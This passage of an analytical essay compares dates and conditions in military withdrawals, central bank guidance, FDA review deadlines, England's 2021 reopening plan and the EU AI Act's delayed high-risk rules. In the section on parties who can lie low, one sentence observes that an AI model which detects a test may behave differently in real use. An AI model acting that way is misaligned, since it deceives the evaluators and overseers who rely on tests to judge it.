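In a 2008 paper on Iraq, Radha Iyengar and Jonathan Monten studied signals from Washington more directly. They compared insurgent attacks in provinces with more and less access to international news after Americans had publicly criticised the war. Their data ran from mid-2003 to late 2007, CBS News reported. They concluded that insurgents responded to signs of weak American resolve. They put the effect at only about 10–20% in an early version quoted by the blog Liberty Corner (2008), but changed that figure in a later revision. They could not tell whether insurgents carried out extra attacks or merely moved ones they had already planned. Criticism of a war is also a much vaguer signal than a withdrawal date.

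Both studies suggest that insurgents pay attention to what foreign governments plan to do. In Iraq, attacks increased after signs that the Americans might leave, but in Afghanistan they decreased after the formal handover, until the troops had gone. An army therefore cannot assume that the level of violence after an announcement shows whether it is succeeding.

### Spending to meet the deadline

Deadlines also changed how the Americans behaved. With 18 months to show results, agencies in Afghanistan increased reconstruction spending by more than 50% between 2009 and 2010. By then American spending exceeded the country's gross domestic product (GDP), although SIGAR estimates that a country can usefully absorb aid worth at most 15% to 45% of its GDP. The US aid agency, USAID, recommended that each manager oversee about $10 million in grants, but some had to oversee $100 million or more. In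 an earlier report, covered by Defense One (2018), SIGAR concluded that agencies had "spent far too much money, far too quickly" and that programmes meant to stabilise the country often made the conflict worse.

One result was a pair of huge diesel generators in Kandahar city. General Stanley McChrystal wanted more electricity quickly to make the Afghan government more popular, and he supported the project over the objections of USAID officials and the Afghan finance minister. The generators burned expensive imported fuel to supply about 650,000 people with power, and were meant to run until permanent power plants were ready. When American fuel subsidies ran out in September 2015, production fell sharply, and by February 2016 only a fifth of the city's residents had electricity.

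The 2014 deadline had a similar effect on military operations. Troops cleared insurgents from an area, began some aid projects and moved on to the next, because they had to hand over the whole country on time. Violence often spiked as soon as they left.

But the rush to spend had started long before Obama set any dates. USAID sacrificed quality to finish the road from Kabul to Kandahar before the 2004 American and Afghan presidential elections. By that year American aid had passed 45% of Afghan GDP. In 2007, when spending almost tripled, Congress was pressing agencies to spend as fast as they could. SIGAR describes the effort as "20 one-year reconstruction efforts, rather than one 20-year effort". The surge deadline made the rush worse, but removing the deadline alone would probably not have ended it.

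### When the conditions are never met

The danger of an open-ended commitment is that the people who judge the conditions may always want more time. American strategy reviews in 2003, 2006, 2008 and 2009 all concluded that the Afghan mission needed more time and resources. Each review led to more of both, and the requests continued. The British analyst Rory Stewart observed in 2011 that every new general in Afghanistan called the situation he had inherited dismal, blamed his predecessor's resources or strategy, and promised a decisive year.

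*We Got Afghanistan Wrong, but There's Still Time to Learn Something* (2021), a Politico essay by a veteran who had advised the Afghan military, defends Biden's decision to leave. The author complains that advocates of a "conditions-based" approach never explained why more of the same would work after nearly 20 years of failure. The author also argues that commanders quoted the saying about watches to excuse their lack of progress, when they had themselves pushed short-term solutions for years. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, reposted part of the essay.

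The conditions were also hard to measure. As many as a third of Afghan soldiers left the ranks each year, and the Americans changed the standards for judging Afghan units during the handover. They also switched from rating battalions to rating brigades, which are larger, and so lost track of how prepared local units were. In the three years after October 2015, the Afghan government lost control of another 16% of the country. Defense Department officials then stopped tracking how much territory the government controlled, so no one could have used that measure as a trigger.

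Critics of open-ended conditions also argue that they remove pressure on the host government, which can rely on foreign troops for as long as it stays weak. There is some evidence of this reliance in Afghanistan, where the army came to depend on American advisers for air support, medical evacuation and leadership. But there is little sign that a deadline produced reform. SIGAR thinks it was a mistake to believe that a decision in Washington could transform how Afghan institutions and powerbrokers behaved. Many of them used the rushed money for their own purposes.

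The Iraqi government had asked for the withdrawal date. The American departure gave Prime Minister Maliki more freedom, and according to Fetzer and colleagues, he took complete control of security and cut funding for the Sunni militias that had worked with the Americans. Sectarian violence flared up, and the Islamic State captured Mosul in 2014.

### Was the date to blame?

Nixon kept his withdrawal timetable secret from North Vietnam, but South Vietnam still fell. The North could judge the withdrawal for itself by watching American troops leave in more than a dozen instalments. The Afghan government kept losing territory after Trump dropped the withdrawal date and promised to follow conditions instead. These cases make it hard to argue that publishing a date, or even having one, was the main cause of failure.

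The Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan suggests a different explanation. The Soviet Union announced a timetable in 1988 and left in 1989. Insurgents reduced their attacks before the departure and resumed them afterwards, much as the Taliban did later. But the government in Kabul survived for about three years, until Soviet economic aid ended and it could no longer pay salaries or buy the loyalty of tribal militias. The government's funding after the troops left seems to have mattered more than its enemies' knowledge of the withdrawal date.

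American commanders had similar doubts about the later Afghan government. In March 2014 General Joseph Dunford told senators that Afghan forces would begin to deteriorate after coalition troops left, and that "the only debate is the pace of that deterioration". SIGAR concludes that rebuilding a country takes a long time and is hardly guaranteed to succeed even then. If so, 18 months was far too short for the surge, and any withdrawal date an American president could have offered voters would also have been too early.

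Setting dates still did harm. Obama announced when the surge would end before it had started, so the Taliban could plan for the departure before the extra troops had achieved anything. In the talks that led to the Doha agreement, the United States abandoned a long-held principle by offering a tentative withdrawal date before the Taliban had begun negotiating with the Afghan government. This gave the Taliban something they badly wanted for little in return. But the United States had already lost much of its bargaining power, because most of its troops had left and the Taliban were gaining ground.

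Governments also chose dates for domestic reasons, but the benefits at home are doubtful. *Withdrawal Deadlines in War* finds little evidence that timetables sustained public support, and suggests that voters may see a deadline as a sign that leaders no longer believe in the war. Support might have fallen even faster without a timetable, but the paper concedes that only a proper statistical analysis could show whether it would have.

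Leaders tend to set withdrawal dates when a war is going badly or voters are tired of it, so bad outcomes would often follow dates even if the dates did no harm. This problem affects every comparison here, and five cases are too few to correct for it.

### When nobody is waiting

The argument that opponents can wait out a deadline depends on their benefiting from holding back. A committee that is late in writing technical standards isn't delaying to gain an advantage after the deadline. Publishing the date helps the committee and everyone who depends on it to plan, without helping an opponent.

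Unlike most other dated steps, withdrawal also takes away much of the army's power to respond. Once the bases had closed, sending troops back would have been slow and politically difficult, and according to Fetzer and colleagues, the Taliban waited for that point. When a law takes effect, the authorities gain powers, so someone who has behaved well until then gains little by misbehaving afterwards.

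Outside war, a party can also lie low if it controls the indicator it is judged by. A company that wants permission to sell a product can look its best during an inspection, and an AI model that detects a test may behave differently in real use. In such cases a quiet period is weak evidence, as it was in Afghanistan. The rush to spend came from officials who had to show results by a certain day, and any agency or company with a deadline can have the same problem.

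## What have civilian authorities learned from dates and conditions?

Although central banks, drug regulators and health ministries seldom face an opponent who gains by waiting, they have had other problems with dates and conditions, often because people understood them differently than the authority intended.

### Why a central bank promises low interest rates

A central bank sets a very short-term interest rate, while households and firms often borrow for years. The rate on a longer loan depends largely on where lenders expect the short-term rate to go. If they expect it to be 0.1% this year, 1.1% next year and 2.1% the year after, they will charge about 1.1% a year on a three-year loan, the average of the three. If the central bank convinces them that it will hold the short-term rate at 0.1% for all three years, the rate on the loan falls to about 0.1%. Economists call statements meant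 to shape these expectations "forward guidance". They are useful in a recession when the short-term rate is already near zero and the bank has little room to cut it.

Forward guidance helps most when a central bank promises to keep rates low for longer than it would otherwise choose. Such a promise is time-inconsistent because the bank will want to raise rates once the economy recovers. Perhaps for this reason, few banks make one. Sutherland (2022), in *Forward guidance and expectation formation*, examined statements by eight central banks over 32 years and found that only half had ever made a real commitment. Banks usually describe what they expect to do and remain free to change their minds.

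### From dates to thresholds

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, at first tied its guidance on interest rates to dates. In August 2011 it announced that rates would probably stay exceptionally low until at least the middle of 2013. In January 2012 it changed this to late 2014, and that September to the middle of 2015. Each change was hard to interpret, because the Federal Reserve might have become either more determined to support the economy or more pessimistic about it. A firm deciding whether to invest would welcome the first but worry about the second.

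In December 2012 the Federal Reserve replaced the date in its interest rate guidance with economic thresholds. It expected to keep its rate near zero at least as long as unemployment was above 6.5%, provided that its inflation forecast for one to two years ahead was no higher than 2.5% and people's long-term expectations of inflation stayed stable. It described these thresholds as consistent with its earlier date, but people could now work out a new date themselves if the recovery sped up or slowed down.

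Once unemployment fell to 6.5%, the Federal Reserve would no longer be bound by its promise not to raise rates, but policymakers would review whether to raise them rather than do so automatically. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, they dropped the threshold and said they would look at a wide range of information. Unemployment fell below 6.5% the next month, but they did not raise rates until December 2015.

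The same method worked less well for the Bank of England. In August 2013, when British unemployment was 7.8%, the bank announced that it would not consider raising its interest rate from 0.5% until unemployment had fallen to 7%, with escape clauses in case inflation or financial stability became a concern. It forecast that unemployment would not reach 7% until 2016, but unemployment fell to 7.1% by the end of 2013 and below 7% a few months later.

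British firms had hired many people while output per worker hardly grew, and pay was still rising slowly. Unemployment of 7% therefore didn't mean that the economy was running short of workers and that inflation would follow. In February 2014 the Bank of England turned to a broader judgement of the economy's spare capacity, and it did not raise its rate until November 2017. The unemployment figures were accurate but no longer a good guide to inflationary pressure. Because the threshold only started a review, the mistake did little harm beyond some loss of credibility for the bank. By the bank's own later judgement, a rule that raised rates automatically at 7% would have increased borrowing costs more than three years too soon.

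### Australia's "2024"

During the pandemic, the Reserve Bank of Australia combined a condition with a date. Its *Review of the RBA's Approach to Forward Guidance* describes the result in unusual detail.

In March 2020 the bank said it would not raise its main rate until Australia was making progress towards full employment and the bank was confident that inflation would stay between 2% and 3%. That November it tightened the condition by requiring actual inflation, not just forecast inflation, to be sustainably in the range. It also began to say when it expected this to happen, which was at first not for at least three years and, from February 2021, not "until 2024 at the earliest".

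The date was a forecast of when the condition would hold. When a journalist called it a pledge, the governor, Philip Lowe, replied, "I haven't pledged anything." Three months later his deputy told an audience that the state of the economy mattered, not the calendar.

The bank raised its rate on 3 May 2022, at least 20 months earlier than it had forecast. Many Australians thought it had broken a promise, and the bank acknowledges considerable damage to its reputation. It says that people found a year easier to remember than a set of economic conditions, and that it had repeated "2024" for months. Investors trusted the forecast less, and around February 2021 they started to price in earlier rises.

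The bank considered describing the uncertainty more fully but decided against it, fearing that this would "muddy" the message and weaken its effect. A vaguer statement would have been easier to keep to, but it would have reassured people less at a time when the bank feared a catastrophe. On the day of the first announcement in March 2020, the yield on three-year government bonds fell by 0.24 percentage points to 0.34%. The bank announced several measures that day and cannot separate their effects.

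The date was harder to change because the bank had also promised to hold down the yield on a particular government bond, which from late 2020 was one maturing in April 2024. If the bank had signalled higher rates before that bond matured, investors would have stopped believing in the yield target. The bank dropped the target only in November 2021, after inflation came in higher than expected, and even then it considered 2024 the most likely date for a rate rise.

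The condition also caused trouble. To explain what "sustainably" meant, the bank pointed to wages. Lowe said in March 2021 that wage growth would probably need to be above 3%, and commentators began to treat this as a target. Some people later thought the bank had waited too long for evidence on wages while inflation was already rising. In hindsight, the bank would have preferred to promise only that it would not raise rates until inflation was between 2% and 3%. That condition would have referred to inflation itself instead of wages, which are one of its causes, and the bank could still have waited longer if it saw a reason to.

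Other central banks made similar forecasts, and the Australian review lists several of them. The table adds when each bank first raised its rate.

| Central bank | What it expected | First rise |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Canada | In October 2020: conditions for a rise not met until 2023 | March 2022 |
| Federal Reserve | In early 2021: no rise until after 2023, according to its median policymaker | March 2022 |
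| Sweden's Riksbank | From November 2021 to February 2022: a first rise in 2024 | April 2022 |
| Reserve Bank of Australia | In February 2021: not until 2024 at the earliest | May 2022 |
| European Central Bank | In late 2021: conditions for a rise unlikely to be met in 2022 | July 2022 |

All five forecasts were wrong in the same direction and largely for the same reasons: the strong recovery from the pandemic and the jump in energy prices after Russia invaded Ukraine. The five errors are therefore closer to one failure than to five independent ones. New Zealand's central bank avoided the problem by promising less. In March 2020 it promised to hold its rate for at least a year, did so, and then used conditions instead of a date.

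### Does the form of the promise matter?

Ehrmann, Gaballo and colleagues (2019) tried to measure whether dates or conditions do more to guide expectations. In *How to signal the future path of interest rates?*, they looked at how much two-year government bond yields moved after surprising economic news. If investors are sure where interest rates are going, news about unemployment or inflation should move yields very little. Their data covered seven advanced economies up to November 2016, in periods when central bank rates were at or below 1%.

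Vague guidance, such as a promise of low rates for "an extended period", made no noticeable difference to how strongly yields reacted to news. Guidance tied to economic conditions reduced the reaction, and dates far in the future almost eliminated it. But dates in the near future made yields react more strongly than they did without guidance. Similarly, forecasters' disagreement about interest rates a year ahead roughly halved under conditional guidance and practically vanished under distant dates, while near dates left it unchanged or slightly increased it.

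Ehrmann and colleagues explain the odd result for near dates with a model in which investors learn from market prices. Each investor knows something about the economy, and trading combines this knowledge into a price that everyone can see. When the central bank makes an announcement, investors rely on it more and on their own knowledge less, so the price carries less information. A strong announcement gives investors enough information to make up for this loss, but a weak one may leave them less certain than before. When the central bank was also buying bonds on a large scale, all types of guidance reduced uncertainty.

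The finding about near dates is not secure. In *Comment on “Can more public information raise uncertainty?”* (2019), the economist Jeffrey Campbell praised the international evidence but urged caution about this result. Coenen, Ehrmann and colleagues had also concluded, in *Communication of monetary policy in unconventional times* (2017), that conditional or long-dated guidance reduces uncertainty more than vague or short-dated guidance. But all four researchers behind the 2019 study that Campbell discussed also worked on the 2017 one, so the agreement between the two studies adds little evidence.

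Sutherland reached a different conclusion. He recorded whether each statement used a date, a condition or general language, and checked how much professional forecasters changed their predictions of interest rates. After a change in guidance, they moved their one-year forecasts in the intended direction by five basis points on average. This is small, because a typical rate change is 25 basis points and guidance sometimes implies several changes. He detected no meaningful difference between dates, conditions and general language. Commitments seemed to have a much stronger effect, but there were too few of them to be sure.

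These results can both be right because Sutherland measured how far guidance moves forecasts, while Ehrmann and colleagues measured how strongly forecasts resist change afterwards. A date may persuade people no better than a condition does and still make them slower to change their minds. This keeps investors calm if the bank's forecast is right, but if it is wrong, those who trust the date ignore news that would warn them. A condition avoids some of this problem because people still have a reason to watch the indicator it names.

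Mixing the forms may also hide differences between them. Sutherland notes that central banks commonly use two or all three kinds of language together, as the Reserve Bank of Australia did. The bank cites research finding that when a statement contains both a condition and a date, the media and markets are likely to focus on the date.

### Drug reviews against the clock

Dates work differently when they apply to the authority's own work. Under a 1992 law, drug companies pay fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return promises to review new drugs on time. By 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of applications within 10 months, or six months for priority drugs. KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* cites figures showing that the average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001. No law forces the FDA to meet the deadlines,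 but Congress has to renew the fees every five years, so the agency has good reason to try.

Three Harvard researchers, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn, compared what happened to drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with what happened to drugs it approved at other times. Carpenter told the Harvard Gazette (2008) that the deadlines made approval faster, but that the agency approved many drugs "right up against the deadline".

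They reported the difference as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. In the original paper, a drug that the FDA approved just before the deadline had 5.5 times the odds of later leaving the market for safety reasons, and 4.4 times the odds of later needing the FDA's most serious type of warning. Drugs rarely leave the market for safety reasons, so the first estimate was very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.3 to 27.8.

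The FDA disputed the data, and the researchers published corrected figures, so the original ratios are a poor guide to the size of the effect. In a 2012 study in the *American Journal of Political Science*, Carpenter and three other colleagues again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that the drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. Evidence from the FDA's advisory committees suggested that the deadlines cut into the discussion at the end of a review, when reviewers settle the hardest questions.

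A simple example shows how a deadline can do this. Suppose 80 drugs would each take between 6 and 14 months to review, spread evenly over that range. With a deadline at 10 months, reviewers finish 40 drugs as before. They must decide on the other 40 in month 10, which shortens those reviews by two months on average and by four months for the hardest drugs. Most decisions now come just before the deadline, and these include all the difficult drugs and all the shortened reviews.

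This evidence is hard to interpret because difficult drugs take longer to review, so more of them would still be under review in the last weeks before a deadline even if nobody rushed. Their safety problems may come from the drugs themselves rather than from haste. It helps to compare them with drugs approved soon after a deadline, which were probably at least as difficult but got extra time. If the drugs approved after the deadline proved safer, haste would be the more likely cause. This comparison is imperfect, though, because reviewers may choose to miss the deadline for the drugs that worry them.

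The FDA's deadline requires a decision but not an approval, so in principle the agency can avoid the danger by refusing a drug or asking for more evidence. The option to refuse protects patients only if reviewers are willing to use it, and a reviewer who is nearly convinced may prefer to approve, because a refusal creates more work later and disappoints both patients and the company.

The FDA may still be right to set deadlines, because patients also suffer when a good drug arrives more than a year late. Counting only the safety problems of approved drugs leaves out the people whom faster reviews helped.

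### England's way out of lockdown

On 22 February 2021, with England in its third national lockdown, the British government published a plan to reopen in four steps. The UK Government's *COVID-19 Response* (2021) contains both conditions and dates. Before each step, ministers would check four tests:

- the vaccination programme was continuing successfully
- vaccines were reducing hospital admissions and deaths sufficiently
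- infection rates did not risk a surge that would put unsustainable pressure on the health service
- new variants of the virus had not fundamentally changed the government's assessment of the risks.

Each step also had an earliest date. The first would start on 8 March, and the others would follow no earlier than 12 April, 17 May and 21 June. The UK Government promised to follow "data, not dates" and called all the dates indicative. It left at least five weeks between steps because the effect of easing restrictions takes about four weeks to appear in the data, and the public and businesses would get one week's notice of the next change.

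Unlike the central banks' thresholds, the four tests contained no numbers, so nobody outside the government could calculate whether infection rates risked a surge or whether a new variant had changed the assessment "fundamentally". The government, which wanted to reopen, both set the tests and judged the results.

The dates also left no slack. The second step could begin on 12 April, exactly five weeks after the first on 8 March, and the later gaps were the same length. These were the shortest gaps the government's own rule allowed, so any bad news would delay the timetable. The rule allowed less time to assess the first step than it appeared to, because that step had two parts. The second part, which let people meet outdoors in small groups, began on 29 March, only two weeks before the second step could begin. The data could not show the full effect of that change in time.

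The first three steps went ahead on their earliest dates. Meanwhile, the Delta variant was spreading. SPI-M-O, a modelling group that advised the government, tracked the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects. Its *Summary of further modelling of easing restrictions* (2021), dated 9 June, estimated that R was 40% to 80% higher for Delta than for Alpha, the previously dominant variant. It put R in England between 1.2 and 1.4, up from between 1.0 and 1.1 shortly before the third step.

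On 14 June, a week before the earliest date for the last step, the government announced a four-week delay, to 19 July. SPI-M-O reported that people received about four million more vaccinations between 21 June and 5 July. But the group's estimate of R in early July was 1.2 to 1.5, slightly higher than before the delay.

The government went ahead anyway, because vaccinated people were much less likely to need hospital treatment. UK Government officials wrote that the July plan rested on the expectation that hospital admissions would rise more slowly than in earlier waves. But in an internal review of the four tests, officials warned that a quick return to normal behaviour could lead to a far higher peak in cases, and that hospitals would probably have to cancel some planned treatment. On the fourth test, the UK Government found that Delta made up about 95% of cases but that the risk from it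 had not changed significantly since the previous review. Because the test had never fixed a point of comparison, it could be met at a later review even if a variant was still as dangerous as when it first caused alarm.

Even so, the delay is good evidence that a condition can override a date. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary*, published in November 2025, credits all four UK governments with learning from earlier lockdowns when they postponed reopening to allow more vaccinations. None of the four had an exit strategy in the first lockdown, and England lifted most restrictions on 4 July 2020 against advice that this was high-risk. The inquiry still saw risk in the 2021 reopening, concluding that the consequences would have been disastrous if the vaccines had been less effective or the later Omicron variant had been as severe as its predecessors.

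### How an earliest date became a promise

British newspapers called 21 June "Freedom Day", although the government had qualified the date with "no earlier than". People planning a wedding or reopening a nightclub needed a date, and this was the only one they had. Each step that arrived on its earliest date made the next date look more certain. Prime Minister Boris Johnson had also presented the way out as cautious but irreversible, which fitted badly with a plan that depended on data. The tests were only for deciding whether to take the next step and included no criteria for reversing one.

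The same words can thus mean different things to the people who write them and the people who use them. The government saw 21 June as the best possible outcome, while a nightclub owner saw it as the date to have staff ready. The Australian forecast of "2024 at the earliest" caused the same confusion, but in that case the bank acted before the time it had described as the earliest likely. The government reopened later than its earliest date, which broke no rule of its own. A delay may still disappoint people as much as a broken promise, but an authority that publishes an earliest date can at least make sure that it never acts before then.

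Publishing a range of dates might help. In February 2021 the government could have given a likely period for the last step, such as 21 June to the end of July, and a reason for each end. The Reserve Bank of Australia reached a similar conclusion about its forecasts and decided to give more attention to a full range of scenarios. But a range is harder to plan around, and people may still remember only the date they like best.

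### Forecasts that nobody wants to change

A forecast starts to go out of date once it is published, and how long it stays in place depends on how hard it is to correct. The British government could move its date with a single announcement, and did so a week in advance. The Reserve Bank of Australia could not move its date without damaging its own yield target, so it kept the date long after markets had begun to doubt it. The FDA's deadlines also rest on a forecast that 10 months is enough to review almost any ordinary drug, whatever reviewers find in the application.

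A better indicator would not have solved everything. Unemployment was easy to check, but it misled the Bank of England within months. England's tests were so vague that they left nearly everything to ministers, yet this helped when circumstances changed. If the government had promised in February 2021 to reopen only when R was below 1, it would have had to keep restrictions in place in July, even though vaccination had made infections much less dangerous. At the FDA, timeliness gets more attention than harm because the agency can count on-time decisions immediately, while the harm from a bad decision may take years to appear.

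Authorities had less trouble when they fixed the date of a decision and left its result open. The Reserve Bank of Australia bought government bonds in fairly short phases during the pandemic. Before each decision on whether to continue, it explained what it would consider, and it decided before the current phase ran out. The bank credits this approach with a smooth end to the purchases in February 2022. In England, the government announced in July 2021 that it would decide on 12 July whether to reopen on the 19th, so people knew when they would get an answer and had a week to act on it.

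## Why did the EU reject a conditional start for its high-risk AI rules?

Between November 2025 and July 2026 the European Union had to decide when the rules on high-risk AI systems, the most demanding part of its AI Act, would start. The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, wanted them to start once companies had the technical standards and guidance they needed to comply. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, preferred fixed dates.

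### The original timetable

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its parts start to apply at different times. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the old and proposed texts, includes the original schedule:

- 2 February 2025: bans on certain practices, such as social scoring
- 2 August 2025: rules on general-purpose models, national authorities and most penalties
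- 2 August 2026: most of the remaining rules, including those for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring
- 2 August 2027: the high-risk rules for products such as medical devices, toys and lifts.

On this schedule, member states would have their authorities in place a year before they had to enforce any high-risk rules. Companies also needed harmonised standards, which set out in technical detail how to meet requirements such as robustness and human oversight. Companies can comply in other ways, but authorities presume that a company following a harmonised standard meets the requirement it covers.

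Drafting the standards took much longer than the timetable allowed. The European Commission asked the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC to write them in May 2023, more than a year before the act entered into force. It amended the request on 14 January 2025 (Smith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). The first draft to reach public consultation did so only on 30 October 2025. It covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its AI systems in line with the law. The iTeh Standards catalogue entry for the draft, *prEN 18286*, gave a forecast publication date of 31 January 2027, six months after the high-risk rules were due to start.

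Other preparations were late too. In November 2025, the Commission reported delays in naming national authorities, which should have been in place three months earlier, and in designating the bodies that check products. It did not publish draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk until 19 May 2026, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*. That was 75 days before the rules were due to start, so a company unsure whether they covered its software had little time to find out and comply.

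### How the conditional start would have worked

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to tie the start to these preparations. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) would have amended the AI Act to create a procedure with four steps:

1. The Commission would assess whether companies had adequate support for complying. This could include standards, the Commission's own guidelines, and common specifications, which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself.
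2. Once satisfied, the Commission would confirm this in a formal decision.
3. The rules would start six months after the decision for the uses listed in Annex III of the act, and 12 months after it for products covered by Annex I.
4. If the rules had not started by 2 December 2027 for listed uses, or by 2 August 2028 for products, they would start on those dates anyway.

| High-risk systems | AI Act of 2024 | Commission proposal | Law adopted in July 2026 |
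|---|---|---|---|
| Listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | Six months after the decision, and by 2 December 2027 at the latest | 2 December 2027 |
| Products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 12 months after the decision, and by 2 August 2028 at the latest | 2 August 2028 |

A decision on 1 January 2027, for example, would have started the rules on 1 July 2027 for listed uses and on 1 January 2028 for products. The Commission could have brought the start forward only by deciding before 2 June 2027 for listed uses and before 2 August 2027 for products. Otherwise, the long-stop dates would have applied.

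This trigger's indicator was weak because the Commission gave no number or checklist for "adequate" support. It could have accepted guidelines alone or waited for every standard. Companies could not have told for themselves whether support was adequate, and England's four tests for reopening had the same weakness. The Commission would also have been judging its own work, because it was responsible for the guidelines and common specifications.

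### Who wanted a date and who wanted a condition

Business groups disagreed about whether to link the start date to standards and official guidance, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service. SMEunited, which represents small firms, considered the link necessary because small firms must be able to rely on both before the rules apply. The European Economic and Social Committee, an official advisory body, also supported the link. CCIA Europe, a technology industry association, agreed that a delay was necessary but wanted fixed deadlines. It proposed the two dates that the Commission had offered as the latest possible start dates.

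Connect Europe and GSMA, which represent telecoms companies, wanted the rules to start a year after the standards were in place. If the standards were complete at the end of 2026, the rules would start at the end of 2027, close to CCIA Europe's date for listed uses. But each further month of delay in the standards would have delayed the rules by a month.

Several governments were more concerned about predictability. The Council of the European Union's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026) collects their February 2026 comments on a draft that already contained fixed dates. Ireland called fixed extensions essential for legal certainty. Denmark also supported definite deadlines, but wanted guidance at least six months before the high-risk rules applied. Finland wanted companies and public bodies to have clarity well before August 2026, and opposed adding new bans to the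 law if they would slow the negotiations.

The negotiations made planning difficult. In *A view from Brussels*, an opinion article for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, Roccia complained that a clear deadline had been replaced by a "clunky and uncertain" timeline. Companies did not know whether the amendment would pass before 2 August 2026. Under the Commission's version, they would not have known the start date even after it passed. Fixed dates removed the uncertainty about the start date but could not help companies while the negotiations continued.

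Consumer and rights groups objected to any delay. The European consumer organisation BEUC argued that the Commission's changes went far beyond targeted amendments, and listed the later start among its concerns. Shortly before the proposal, civil society groups and trade unions had called for an immediate halt to attempts to reopen the AI Act and other digital laws. In the Commission's consultation that autumn, several business representatives asked for a new timetable, while campaign groups and citizens disputed the need for one. Small firms asked for guidance and simpler compliance rather than changes to the law.

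### Savings without a comparison

The Commission estimated that its whole proposal would save roughly €297 million to €433 million in administrative costs. Niestadt puts the savings from delaying the high-risk rules at €68 million to €204 million. Both ranges are €136 million wide, so the timetable seems to account for nearly all the uncertainty in the total. These figures cover companies' savings but not the harm to people whom a flawed system might wrongly refuse a job or a loan during the delay.

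The Commission did not prepare an impact assessment, the study in which it normally compares different ways of reaching a goal. It described the amendments as technical and said no policy options "could meaningfully be tested and compared". But fixed dates were an obvious alternative, and within three months both the Council and Parliament had put them in their drafts. The Commission's own guidance calls for an assessment when it has a choice between policy options, and in September 2025 Parliament had asked for an assessment with every legislative proposal.

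Legislators had no comparison of a conditional start with a fixed date, so they had to weigh the two mainly on the arguments of interested groups and governments. A comparison might have estimated how likely the standards were to arrive early, how much notice companies needed, and how much harm each month of delay might cause.

### How the latest dates became the only dates

A Council draft of 23 January 2026 and a Parliament draft of 5 February replaced the condition with fixed dates. The Council settled its negotiating position on 13 March and Parliament on 26 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026).

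Talks on the law then failed on 28 April over a separate dispute about AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus Deal Reached*. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May after a nine-hour session. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The vote covered the whole package, including new bans on AI-generated sexual images, so it is a poor measure of support for the dates.

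The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. It gave companies 16 more months for listed uses and 12 more for products. Until that week, a cautious company had to be ready for the rules to start in August.

Parliament and Council gave their official reasons in recital 40, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026). They kept most of the Commission's explanation of why the old date would not work, including the late standards and authorities. They replaced the Commission's conditional start with two dates but did not explain why they had dropped the condition.

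The recital comes closest to an explanation at its end, where it calls for the Commission to have the supporting measures ready "in due time" to ensure legal certainty and avoid further delays. Readiness, which had been a condition for starting the rules, became a task for the Commission. The recital sets no deadline for this task, and a recital explains a law without itself creating an obligation.

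The articles of the law do set some deadlines. The full text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, requires the Commission to publish guidelines by 1 August 2027 on how the AI rules fit with existing product laws. That gives manufacturers a year before their rules start. The Commission must also publish guidance by 2 September 2027 on how companies should monitor high-risk systems after putting them on the market, a duty that the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists for that month. This deadline is three months before the rules for listed uses start, which is half the notice that Denmark wanted.

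### What the EU gave up and what it gained

If the standards and guidance are late, the rules start on the same final dates under both the Commission's version and the adopted law. The two versions differ only if the standards and guidance are ready early.

In May 2026, Mondaq reported that the full set of standards was not expected before late 2026. If the Commission had confirmed at the end of December 2026 that support was adequate, the rules would have started at the end of June 2027 for listed uses and at the end of December 2027 for products. Those dates are about five and seven months earlier than the rules will now start. This is a favourable case, since The Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), dated 12 November, still describes the classification guidelines as a draft.

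A few months' delay can have effects that last for years because high-risk systems already on the market are exempt. Under Recital 39, the exemption covers a whole type and model, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the start date can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A credit-scoring system for private banks launched in November 2027 could therefore still be exempt in 2032. Many AI systems change too often to stay exempt that long, but the exemption gives companies a reason to launch before the deadline and then avoid major changes.

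The Commission's version would have kept this exemption, but companies would have been less certain how long they had to use it. A fixed date helps both companies that want to comply on time and those that want to launch before the rules apply.

The extra notice is valuable to companies that want to comply. When the law entered into force, they knew that the rules for listed uses would start in 16 months. Under the conditional version, they might have had only six months' notice. They could have prepared for the earliest possible date, but that work might have been wasted if the standards turned out differently.

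Fixed dates also prevent slow work on standards from delaying the rules. Under the conditional version, drafters of the standards who disliked the rules could have gained by dragging out the work, though only until the long-stop dates. There is no sign that anyone did this. Companies that rely on the standards now have a stronger reason to want them finished, because the rules will apply even if the standards are not ready.

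Roccia reported that opinions differed on whether a firm target would help the standards bodies reach agreement. Experience so far supports both sides. The full set of standards was not ready by the original firm target of 2 August 2026, but CEN and CENELEC published the quality management standard by the end of July 2026, six months before the date forecast in the catalogue.

### Is the new date believable?

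A company deciding when to prepare has to consider whether the EU will postpone the rules again. Suppose that preparing early costs it an extra €30,000 if there is another postponement, because it must redo some work when the final standards appear. If it waits and the date holds, it pays an extra €60,000 for rushed work. With p as the chance of another postponement, waiting is cheaper when

30,000 × p > 60,000 × (1 − p)

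This is true when p is above two-thirds. The 2026 postponement gives companies a reason to raise their estimate of p, though perhaps not that far.

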